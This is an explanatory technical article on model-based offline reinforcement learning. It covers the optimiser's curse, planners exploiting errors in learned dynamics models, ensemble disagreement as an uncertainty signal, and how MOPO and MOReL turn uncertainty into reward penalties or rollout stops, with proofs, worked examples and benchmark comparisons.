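# Ensemble disagreement among learned value and dynamics models as a warning signal

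## Why does a planner seek out the mistakes of its learned models?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience to choose actions that bring it reward. Many agents use one learned model to predict what an action will lead to and another to predict how much reward will follow in the long run, then take the course of action with the best predicted result. But learned models make errors, and some of those errors make a bad course look good, so a search for the best predicted result tends to pick one of these bad courses. A common safeguard is to train several models to make the same prediction and treat their disagreement as a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

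### States, models and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, so γ = 0.9 gives the agent an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps, and γ = 0.99 gives it 100. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

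Agents seldom know the transition rule, so a learned function called a dynamics model stands in for it. The model predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. Engineers fit it to recorded transitions. Some researchers call this a world model. *World Models*, a 2026 survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, describes this as the narrow sense of the term, which other researchers now also use for general-purpose simulators. Applying a dynamics model repeatedly, with each output as the next input, produces a sequence of imagined steps called a rollout. An error at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

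A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state, V(s), or from a state and an action, Q(s, a). Engineers usually train it by bootstrapping. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, they move Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the policy would take next. Because the target contains another estimate, the agent can learn from single transitions without waiting to see how an episode ends. For the same reason an overestimate at s′ leaks back into s, and from there into the states that lead to s. (Statisticians use "bootstrap" for something else, the resampling of a dataset, which goes by the name of data resampling here.)

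Planners often combine the two. They roll the dynamics model forward k steps from the current state s₀, add up the predicted rewards, and let the value function account for everything afterwards:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Either the value model or the dynamics model can be wrong. When the agent learns online, while acting in the real environment, errors in the dynamics model tend not to last. The agent tries a behaviour that looked good because of the error, the behaviour fails, and the failure enters the training data. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as what usually happens.

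In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and has no further contact with the environment, which suits fields such as driving and healthcare, where trial and error is costly or dangerous. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that no new data will then correct the model's mistakes, and that the model grows less accurate the further the agent moves from the recorded behaviour. States and actions that the data cover poorly are called out of distribution, or off-support. An agent that stayed within the data would avoid most of the model's errors, but Yu and colleagues argue that it would also miss better policies, since the recorded behaviour is usually suboptimal and may come from a different task.

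### The optimiser's curse

A planner tends to choose options with favourable errors even when the planner has no flaw and the model has no systematic bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect for ordinary decisions, such as a firm choosing among projects by their estimated value. Suppose that every estimate is unbiased, so that the error averages zero for any project named in advance. The project with the highest estimate will still, on average, be worth less than its estimate, because a lucky error is one of the ways a project can come out on top.

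The size of the disappointment is easy to work out in simple cases. Take three options that are all truly worth zero, and give each an independent estimate with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and all of that is error. With ten options it averages 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof that the effect does not depend on these particulars. Let i\* be the option with the highest estimate and i′ the option that is truly best. Then

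estimate(i\*) − true(i\*) ≥ estimate(i\*) − true(i′) ≥ estimate(i′) − true(i′)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is truly better than i′, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than i\*. The last expression averages zero because the noise doesn't affect which option is truly best. The average disappointment is therefore zero or more, whatever the shape of the noise.

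Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment. When the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) that replaced the original article's figure of 0.22. This is so even though the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. Errors shared by all the options also do less damage, because they raise or lower every estimate together and don't change the ranking.

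This problem is worse for a planner, which may compare thousands of action sequences. For a thousand equally good options with independent estimates, the calculation above gives a disappointment of about 3.2 standard deviations. That figure is only a guide, because real plans overlap and so their errors are not independent. A dynamics model also makes small errors where data are plentiful and may make large ones where data are scarce, so the extreme estimates come mostly from the regions the agent knows least about.

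*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) reports that, on simulated walking and swimming robots, policy optimisation went to the regions with too little data and performance became unstable. The paper also explains why the usual defences against overfitting fall short. Cross-validation tests a model on data from the same distribution as its training data, but policy optimisation moves the agent off that distribution. Testing the finished policy from new starting states helps only a little if the same model scores it, because the model's errors are still there.

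### Model exploitation

Model exploitation occurs when a planner or policy chooses actions because a learned model wrongly predicts that they will earn high reward. The best-known case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a dynamics model on 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible, and then trained an agent entirely inside the model. In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, which is impossible in the actual game.

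Their table of scores is weaker evidence than it looks. In one setting the agent survived 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, slightly worse than random play. That setting made the model almost deterministic, and *World Models* (2018), the longer version of the paper, explains that the monsters in the model then never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent therefore had no need to search for mistakes to exploit. With more randomness in the model, the gap closed and then reversed, with the agent surviving 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

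Some recent experiments found little exploitation of model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, in which an acrobot (a two-link pendulum) swings itself upright, and suggests that this is due to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tests whether a planner that follows gradients through the model exploits it more than one that samples plans at random. All the planners overestimated returns, by 2.05 to 2.19 units over 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 over 30-step plans. The gradient method alone overestimated the most at 20 and 30 steps, by a small margin, while a combination of gradients and sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling did. The paper attributes the general overestimation to a value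 function deliberately fitted towards the high end of the returns.

This optimism would be harmless if it raised the estimated value of every plan by the same amount. It causes harm when it changes how the plans rank. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair exists in any set of policies rich enough to allow every small adjustment of the action probabilities. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as the environment does, and cases where all policies tie under either the model or the environment. Outside these exceptions, a model that ties some policies the environment ranks differently must also reverse the order of others.

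The theorem concerns existence, and a given search may never land on the reversed pair. Nor need the reversal be large. The paper therefore also asks when reversals larger than some tolerance ε become impossible, meaning that the model and the environment never both separate two policies by more than ε in opposite directions. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with δ as the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities (the total variation distance), the guarantee holds as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

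H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

For a model with δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 10 steps, reversals larger than about 0.8 are ruled out, where the greatest possible return is 10. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, only reversals larger than about 50 are ruled out, where the greatest possible return is 100. Small errors in the model can therefore allow very large errors of choice when the agent plans far ahead, which is consistent with the explanation *Dream-MPC* gives for its good result.

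### Ensembles and what their disagreement measures

Where an agent has no data, it cannot check its predictions against the truth, but it can compare the predictions of an ensemble, a set of models trained to predict the same thing. The models differ in their random initial weights, their training data, or their design. Kurutach and colleagues used the simplest variant, in which all models learned from the same data and differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training batches. They kept optimising the policy as long as it improved under at least about 70% of the models.

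Disagreement is the spread of the ensemble's predictions for one input, measured as a standard deviation, a variance or the largest distance between any two members. The models' predictions end up close together where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same facts, but their accidental differences show where data are scarce and little constrains them. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) therefore uses disagreement between dynamics models to approximate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data or imperfect learning and which more data could reduce.

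Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, and models can agree even when it is high. Ten models that have each seen a million throws of a fair die will all give every face a probability of about one sixth. They are right to agree, although the next throw is still unpredictable. If each model sees only a different handful of throws, their probabilities will vary until more throws bring them together. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (2021) names both kinds of uncertainty as sources of model error. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates that the agent has gone beyond what it has learned, so a useful warning signal has to distinguish between the two.

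### Three places to look for conflict

An agent can compare its learned dynamics models by giving each the same state and action and measuring how far apart their predicted next states are. It can also compare its value functions' estimates, Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) and so on, for the same state and action. The value estimates can differ widely even where the dynamics models agree, because a value estimate also depends on everything expected to happen later.

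The remaining conflict can arise with only one value function and one dynamics model. The value function estimates the value of a state s as V(s). A rollout from s under the same policy gives a second estimate, which is the sum of the imagined rewards plus the discounted value of the state where the rollout stops. If both models were right, the two estimates would match on average. A gap means that at least one model is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

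An agent can use such a signal for pessimism, scoring an option below its average estimate by an amount that grows with the uncertainty. MOPO does this with dynamics models, while MOReL, another offline method from 2020, ends a rollout once the uncertainty passes a fixed threshold. The simplest form of pessimism is the lower confidence bound, which is the ensemble mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

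An example with three value functions and three plans is enough to show what the bound can and cannot do. The standard deviations below are calculated with a divisor of three, treating the three scores as the whole ensemble.

| Plan | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| B | 30, 5, 4 | 13 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
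| C | 19, 20, 21 | 20 | 0.8 | 19.2 |

If only A and B are available, an agent that chooses by the mean score picks B because of a single score of 30 that the other two value functions contradict. This is the optimiser's curse, caused here by one outlying estimate. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean picks A, as would one that subtracts any multiple above about 0.27.

If we add plan C, whose true value is 5, both rules pick it. All three value functions overrate C by about 15, so the spread is as small as it is for A. Subtracting a larger multiple of the standard deviation does not help, because it lowers the scores of A and C equally and C stays ten points ahead. Ranking the plans by the lowest of their three scores also puts C first. When all the members of an ensemble err in the same direction, this shared error produces no disagreement.

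## How do MOPO and MOReL turn uncertainty into a penalty or a stop?

A lower confidence bound adjusts one score per plan, but the model can go wrong at every step of a rollout, so a pessimistic planner also needs a rule for combining uncertainty across steps. MOPO (Yu and colleagues) and *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) each provide one. Both methods alter the learned dynamics model, MOPO by lowering rewards and MOReL by ending rollouts, and then run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm inside the altered model.

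### How errors at single steps add up

MOPO starts from an equation for the gap between a policy π's return in the learned model, η̂(π), and its return in the real environment, η(π). Let v(s) be the policy's true expected return from state s onwards. The agent doesn't know v, but the proof requires only that v exists.

Yu and colleagues prove the equation with a series of mixed runs. In each one the policy spends its first j steps in the learned model and the rest in the real environment. If Wⱼ is the return of such a run, then W₀ is the real return, and Wⱼ approaches the imagined return as j grows. The gap is therefore a sum of small changes:

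η̂(π) − η(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

Neighbouring runs differ in a single transition. In Wⱼ the real environment produces the state after step j, and in Wⱼ₊₁ the learned model produces it. Everything before that transition is the same in both runs. Everything after it happens in the real environment, so its worth is v. The difference between the two runs is then γʲ⁺¹ times the expected value of

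G(s, a) = (average v(s′) under the learned model) − (average v(s′) under the real environment)

Adding up all the differences gives the telescoping lemma:

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ × (expected discounted sum of G(s, a) along imagined rollouts)

According to the lemma, a wrong prediction adds nothing to the gap if the predicted state has the same value as the real one. The sum runs over the states that the policy visits in the learned model, not in the real environment, so an agent that knew G could calculate the gap from rollouts in the model without acting in the real environment.

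It cannot know G, because v depends on the real environment. But G has a limit that depends only on how wrong the dynamics model is. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, every value lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). Let d be the total variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Then the two averages of v differ by at most d × r_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 can shift the average by 1, which is as much as the highest reward for a step.

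Yu and colleagues also give a version for smooth values. If v changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, then G is at most L times a distance between the two predictions. When both the model and the environment are deterministic, this distance is the one between the predicted and real next states. Yu and colleagues prefer the version with bounded rewards because they usually could not verify that v is smooth.

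### The admissible error estimator and the lower bound

Both versions have the form |G(s, a)| ≤ c × d(s, a), where c is a constant and d is the model's error at that state and action. Yu and colleagues call a function u an admissible error estimator if d(s, a) ≤ u(s, a) for every state and every action. Given such a function, they set λ = γc and replace the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

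At every step, the penalty λu(s, a) is at least as large as the overstatement γG(s, a) that the model's error could cause. A policy's return in the penalised model, η̃(π), is therefore never higher than its real return, η(π), so an agent that maximises η̃ maximises a lower bound on its real return.

We can then compare the resulting policy π̂ with any other policy π using a chain of inequalities. Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the imagined rollouts of π.

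η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π)

The first inequality is the floor just described. The second holds because π̂ is the best policy in the penalised model, and the equality writes out the penalty. The last step uses the telescoping lemma again, because the model's estimate of π's true return may also be too low by up to λε(π), and this second λε(π) gives the factor of two.

The policy that recorded the data should have a small ε, since the model learned from the states it visited, so π̂ should do about as well as that policy or better. A policy that visits states outside the data may have a higher return but also a higher ε, and π̂ is guaranteed only to come within 2λε of its return. The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99. If u is 0.001 at every step, π̂ may fall short of the other policy by 19.8, out of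 a maximum possible return of 100. If u is 0.01, the permitted shortfall is 198, which is more than the maximum return, so the guarantee excludes no outcome.

MOPO's lower bound on the real return depends on the estimator bounding the model's error for every state and every action, including those missing from the data. Yu and colleagues assume an oracle that does this, and say that their practical estimator has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) likewise distinguishes MOPO's intended lower bound from the ensemble heuristics used in practice to approximate the true error. If the heuristic underestimates the error somewhere, the penalised return there may exceed the real one.

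### What MOPO computes in practice

MOPO's implementation trains seven neural networks and keeps the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward, with a mean and a standard deviation for each predicted quantity. To compute the uncertainty estimator u(s, a), MOPO combines each network's standard deviations into one number and takes the largest of the five results.

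The agent starts each rollout from a recorded state. At every step it picks one network at random to supply the next state and reward, subtracts λu from the reward, and stores the result. Rollouts are short, one or five steps in the main benchmark tests. Soft actor-critic, an existing algorithm that trains a policy together with value functions, then learns from a mixture of 5% recorded and 95% imagined transitions. Because the value functions learn from penalised rewards, bootstrapping carries each penalty back to the states that lead to it, including states in other rollouts.

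Engineers choose λ by hand. The values for the main benchmark ranged from 0.5 to 5. These are not comparable to the 99 calculated above, because u now measures a spread in the units of the states rather than a difference in probabilities. Yu and colleagues recommend a larger λ where the heuristic underestimates the true error and a smaller one where it overestimates it.

MOPO's default penalty would work with a single network because it does not compare the ensemble members' predictions. Descriptions of MOPO often get this wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that MOPO-style methods typically estimate epistemic uncertainty by ensemble disagreement. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also describes MOPO and MOReL together as penalties based on estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

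Large disagreement can come with a small MOPO penalty, and vice versa. Suppose that three networks predict next positions of 1, 3 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. They disagree widely, but the penalty is only 0.1λ. If all three instead predict position 3 with a standard deviation of 2, they agree, but the penalty is 2λ. A well-trained ensemble should produce the second pattern in a noisy environment with plenty of data, where the spread is aleatoric. Yu and colleagues wanted their estimator to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and they used the largest predicted spread instead of the average to be more cautious. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the penalty "Max Aleatoric", which describes it better than "disagreement" does, although a network's predicted spread may also grow where it has little data.

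Yu and colleagues tested disagreement as a variant of the penalty, measuring it as the largest distance between any member's average prediction and the ensemble's overall average. They also tried no penalty, and a penalty equal to the model's true prediction error, which they could calculate in some simulators. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over six training runs with different random seeds. The "mixed" tasks use standard benchmark data, while halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle require simulated robots to behave differently from how they behave in the data.

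| Penalty | halfcheetah-mixed | walker2d-mixed | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (default) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

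Predicted spread and disagreement did equally well on the two standard tasks, and predicted spread did somewhat better on the two new ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that both penalties did significantly better than none. The exception is halfcheetah-mixed, where the agent without a penalty had the same average and only a wider scatter. The benefit of a penalty is clearest on ant-angle. On halfcheetah-jump, the scatter without a penalty was so large that some runs must have gone well and others very badly.

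Another result is a reason for caution about that last figure. MBPO, the earlier online method on which MOPO builds, averaged 2,971 over three seeds on halfcheetah-jump. That is almost 4,000 points away from the last figure, although the two agents are nearly identical: the researchers describe MBPO as essentially MOPO without the penalty. The true error was meant to show the best that any penalty could achieve, but the default penalty scored higher on the same task. This can happen because, by the telescoping lemma, the ideal penalty depends on how much an error affects value, and a large error in the predicted state may have very little effect.

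### How MOReL decides where to stop

MOReL divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. In theory, a pair is known if the total variation distance between the learned and true next-state probabilities is guaranteed to be at most a tolerance α, and unknown otherwise. Kidambi and colleagues call the function that makes this division an unknown state-action detector. They stress that it concerns what the agent can guarantee, so the model may be perfectly accurate at a pair labeled unknown.

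The method then builds a pessimistic version of the learned model with one extra state, HALT. A known pair leads to the model's predicted next state. An unknown pair leads to HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. All other rewards are unchanged. Kidambi and colleagues assume for this construction that the reward function is known.

Their guarantee limits how far a policy's return in the pessimistic model, J_p(π), can lie from its real return, J(π). Let R be the largest possible size of a reward, positive or negative, and set κ = R. Let D₀ be the total variation distance between the true and the learned distributions of starting states, and let T be the number of steps that the policy takes in the real environment before it reaches an unknown pair. Then

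J_p(π) ≤ J(π) + E

J_p(π) ≥ J(π) − E − 2R/(1 − γ) × (average of γᵀ)

where E = 2R/(1 − γ) × D₀ + 2γR/(1 − γ)² × α

The proof compares a run of the policy in the learned model with a run in the real environment. At each known pair, the two runs can be made to take the same transition with probability at least 1 − α, and summing the probabilities that they have separated gives the α term. HALT gives the worst possible reward forever, so stopping never makes a policy look better than it is. Stopping can make a good policy look worse, but by no more than 2R/(1 − γ), discounted by the time it takes to reach HALT.

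With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy that reaches an unknown state-action pair immediately may lose up to 200 in the pessimistic model. The maximum loss falls to about 27 if the policy first reaches one after 200 steps, and to about 1.3 after 500 steps. The α term is 198 when α = 0.01, which is about the whole range of possible returns, and it drops to about 2 only when α is 0.0001.

If the planner finds the best policy in the pessimistic model, its real return falls short of the best possible by at most 2E plus the last term above, evaluated for the optimal policy. More data reduces E, but not the loss that arises when the optimal policy has to pass through states the data never cover. Kidambi and colleagues show that no method can always avoid this loss. They construct a chain of states with a reward at the far end and, for most of the chain, the data never show which action leads onward.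 Any policy learned from such data has to guess, and the expected time to reach the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In the worst case, no offline algorithm can do better than MOReL by more than a logarithmic factor.

Like MOPO, MOReL replaces the theoretical test with something an engineer can compute. Its implementation trains four dynamics models that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training batches. For each state and action it takes the largest distance between any two of the predicted next states:

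disc(s, a) = largest value of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ over all pairs of models i and j

MOReL's measure is disagreement in the proper sense. The researchers calculated it for every state-action pair in the dataset and set the threshold at the mean plus β standard deviations, tuning β for each dataset. A rollout that exceeds the threshold ends there with a large negative reward. Low disagreement does not guarantee low true error, however. The detector misses errors that the models share, so the error in states labelled known can exceed the theorem's bound, α.

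Kidambi and colleagues tested different thresholds on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, setting each as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset. At a tenth of that value, the policy earned 1,315 in the pessimistic model and 2,082 in the real simulator. At the full value, it earned 3,543 and 3,596. With no detector, it earned 3,656 in the learned model but only 2,810 in the simulator, as expected when a policy exploits errors in the model. HALT carried no negative reward in these runs. Ending the episode early was a sufficient penalty because the robot earns positive rewards for as long as it keeps moving forward.

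### One imagined trajectory under both methods

Suppose a robot plans to jump across a ditch to reach better ground. Its learned model predicts five steps, after which the task ends, and the predictions are uncertain only for the jump at step 3. For simplicity, the example omits discounting and uses the same uncertainty values for both methods, although in practice MOPO would use predicted spread and MOReL would use disagreement. MOPO's λ is 1, MOReL's threshold is 1, and MOReL's κ is 4, the highest reward in the task.

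| Step | Imagined reward | Uncertainty | Reward under MOPO | Reward under MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 (jump) | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 | −4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | −4 |
| Total | 11 | 2.1 | 8.9 | −5 |

The robot could also stay on its own side, where each step has a reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. That plan scores 4.5 under MOPO and 5 under MOReL, so an agent using MOPO jumps and one using MOReL stays.

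If the jump works, the agent using MOPO earns 11 and the other agent earns 5. If the robot falls into the ditch after collecting the reward for step 3, the jump earns only 3 in total, less than the 5 from staying. By the telescoping lemma, the gap of 8 between the imagined 11 and the real 3 comes from the one wrong transition, which leads to a state worth 8 under the model but nothing in reality. MOPO's lower bound of 8.9 fails here because it is far above the real return of 3. An admissible estimator would have produced a penalty of at least 8 at step 3, but this one produced 1.5. With λ above 3.75, the agent using MOPO would have stayed too.

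Yu and colleagues favour the soft penalty because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, as in the successful jump, which a hard stop would have cut short. The advantage of a hard stop is that later rewards cannot offset it. If the model wrongly predicted a reward of 400 on the far side of the ditch, no moderate λ would keep MOPO's agent from jumping, whereas MOReL ignores everything after the stop.

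MOPO also penalises uncertainty that is too small to trigger a stop in MOReL. A plan with an uncertainty of 0.9 at each of its five steps loses 4.5 under MOPO and nothing under MOReL, since no single step reaches the threshold. Kidambi and colleagues found that a very strict threshold in MOReL made optimisation slow or noisy, which they attribute to the abrupt changes in reward when episodes end early.

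### The benchmark results of 2020

Both papers reported results on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. The tests covered three simulated robots (halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d) and four kinds of data. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Mixed" data, also called medium-replay, contain everything an agent recorded in training until it reached a set level of skill. "Medium-expert" data combine runs of a fully trained policy with weaker runs. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

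On twelve datasets, Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, simple imitation of the data and three methods that learn without a dynamics model. Averaged over six seeds, MOPO had the highest score on six datasets. It beat MBPO on eleven, which is the best evidence in the paper that the penalty helps. Yu and colleagues describe MOPO as strongest on most of the medium-expert datasets, but in their table it ranks first on only one of the three. On the hopper medium-expert dataset, it scored 23.7, against 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for simple imitation. It also did poorly on the medium datasets, which the researchers suspect contain too little variety of action for a model to generalise well.

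Two tasks designed for the MOPO paper test whether an agent can do better than its data. Halfcheetah-jump uses data from a robot learning to run, with the rewards recalculated to favour jumping. MOPO's return of 4,017 was more than twice that of the best recorded episode, 1,809. In ant-angle, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531 at 30 degrees, against a recorded best of 2,312, but only 841 at 60 degrees, against a recorded best of 1,954. At 90 degrees its return was negative. The penalty lets an agent go somewhat beyond its data, but the gains disappear when the new task differs too much from the old one.

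MOReL's main test used four robots, with five datasets of a million time steps for each robot, and averaged the results over five seeds. MOReL had the best result in 12 of the 20 cases, with all ten for ant and hopper, two of the five for walker, and none for halfcheetah. The researchers copied the comparison figures from earlier work. A version without the detector already matched some earlier offline methods, but on three of the robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement.

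Kidambi and colleagues later added D4RL results, averaged over three seeds. MOReL's mean score was 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for CQL, which trains cautious value functions without a dynamics model. The table below averages the published scores by robot. The MBPO scores come from the paper by Yu and colleagues.

| Robot | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
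| halfcheetah | 29.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 47.1 |
| hopper | 28.8 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 64.3 |
| walker2d | 12.8 | 28.8 | 65.1 | 53.2 |

MOReL did better than MOPO on all eight hopper and walker2d datasets and worse on all four halfcheetah datasets. The methods also differ in their uncertainty measure, policy-improvement algorithm and rollout length (one or five steps for MOPO, up to 400 or 500 for MOReL), so these results don't show that a hard stop is better than a soft penalty for hopper and walker2d. The scoring also differed. Yu and colleagues reported MOPO's performance at the end of training, while Kidambi and colleagues averaged MOReL's over the last 100 iterations.

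Both teams also chose their settings in ways that an agent with only a fixed dataset could not. Yu and colleagues searched over λ and the rollout length for each dataset and reported the best final performance, and Kidambi and colleagues set their parameters using trial runs in the real simulator. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found this practice across the field and warn that published scores are often not comparable, because they partly reflect how much each team tuned its method. They propose fixing the range of settings for each method in advance and counting every trial run in the real environment.

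High scores may also come partly from the datasets. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained several offline algorithms on rewards that were zero, random or the opposite of the true ones. Many of the resulting policies still performed well. A pessimistic agent tries to stay where it has data, which is enough to do well if the data contain mostly sensible behaviour. The experiments did not include MOPO or MOReL, but the paper's proof covers both. Li and colleagues recommend testing offline methods with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate this effect from skilful planning.

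### Later alternatives to the penalty and the stop

Several later methods stayed pessimistic without explicitly estimating uncertainty. *COMBO* (2021) largely follows MOPO but makes the value function conservative instead of changing the rewards. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) explains that training lowers the values of state-action pairs that are common in imagined rollouts and raises those of recorded pairs. This avoids having to estimate the model's error, which can be hard to do accurately. COMBO also chooses its main settings from the dataset alone.

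RAMBO, which He also reviews, trains a pessimistic dynamics model, one that fits the data while predicting the lowest returns for the current policy that the data allow. The RAMBO paper argues that COMBO's adjustments create false peaks in the value function where a policy can get stuck. ARMOR also trains the policy and model against each other, but judges the policy by its worst-case improvement over a reference policy. With the right settings, this should prevent the agent from performing worse than the policy already in use. The review by He concludes that none of these methods offers an absolute performance guarantee that holds for every dataset.

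*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) challenges MOPO more directly. It illustrates the drawback of a penalty with a choice between two slot machines. The data contain only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. An ensemble trained on these data disagrees roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second pays out every time. An agent without the penalty tries the second machine briefly and then keeps playing whichever is better, so it risks a small loss for a possible large gain.

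Their method, NEUBAY, trains a policy that can adapt in this way after deployment because it uses its past observations. NEUBAY still uses disagreement between dynamics models, but only to decide where to end a rollout. Unlike reaching MOReL's HALT state, ending a rollout carries no penalty, and the value function estimates the rest of the return as usual. Rollouts typically run for 64 to 512 steps, which reduces the agent's dependence on that estimate. With γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only about 0.05 after 300.

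Ni and colleagues found that NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods overall across 33 datasets, with the best published result on seven. On the realistic tasks, it did best when the data came from poor policies, or from medium-quality policies with moderate coverage. In these cases an agent has the most to gain by departing from the recorded behaviour.

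## Does disagreement between dynamics models track their real error?

An offline agent cannot measure how wrong its dynamics model is, so MOPO and MOReL use a number computed from an ensemble instead. That number is useful only if it is larger where the model's error is larger. Researchers can check this in a simulator or on held-out transitions, where they know what actually followed each action.

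### What a correlation with error can show

The usual test starts with a large set of states and actions. For each one, the researchers calculate the ensemble's disagreement about the next state and the distance between the predicted and the real next state. They rank all the inputs twice, once by disagreement and once by error, and compare the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If there are no ties,

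ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of inputs. The value is 1 when the two orders are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Pearson's correlation, the more familiar kind, measures how closely the raw values follow a straight line, so a few huge errors can dominate it.

The rank correlation ρ can be high even when the signal is poorly calibrated, meaning that the spread is much smaller or larger than the errors. For example, if the errors in a robot's predicted position are 1, 2 and 3 metres and the ensemble's disagreement is 1, 2 and 3 millimetres, ρ is 1. A robot that used 3 millimetres as its safety margin could still hit a wall, because its predicted position can be wrong by 3 metres.

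A high correlation also doesn't limit the worst-case error. Suppose that disagreement ranks 1,000 predictions perfectly by error, except that the prediction with the largest error has the lowest disagreement. The formula still gives ρ = 0.994. Random sampling would pick the exception about once in a thousand tries, but a planner that searches for high reward and low uncertainty will be led to it if the error makes an action look good. MOPO's lower bound also fails in this case.

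### Six penalties compared

The broadest comparison comes from Lu, Ball and colleagues, in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They tested six penalties, including MOPO's largest predicted spread and MOReL's largest distance between two members. Two more are the standard deviation and the variance of the ensemble as a whole. If member i predicts a quantity with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the ensemble's variance is

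(average of the σᵢ²) + (variance of the μᵢ)

The left-hand term is the noise the members predict, and the right-hand term is their disagreement. In the earlier example, three networks predict positions of 1, 3 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. MOPO's measure is 0.1, but the ensemble's standard deviation is 1.64. If all three instead predict position 3 with a standard deviation of 2, both measures are 2.

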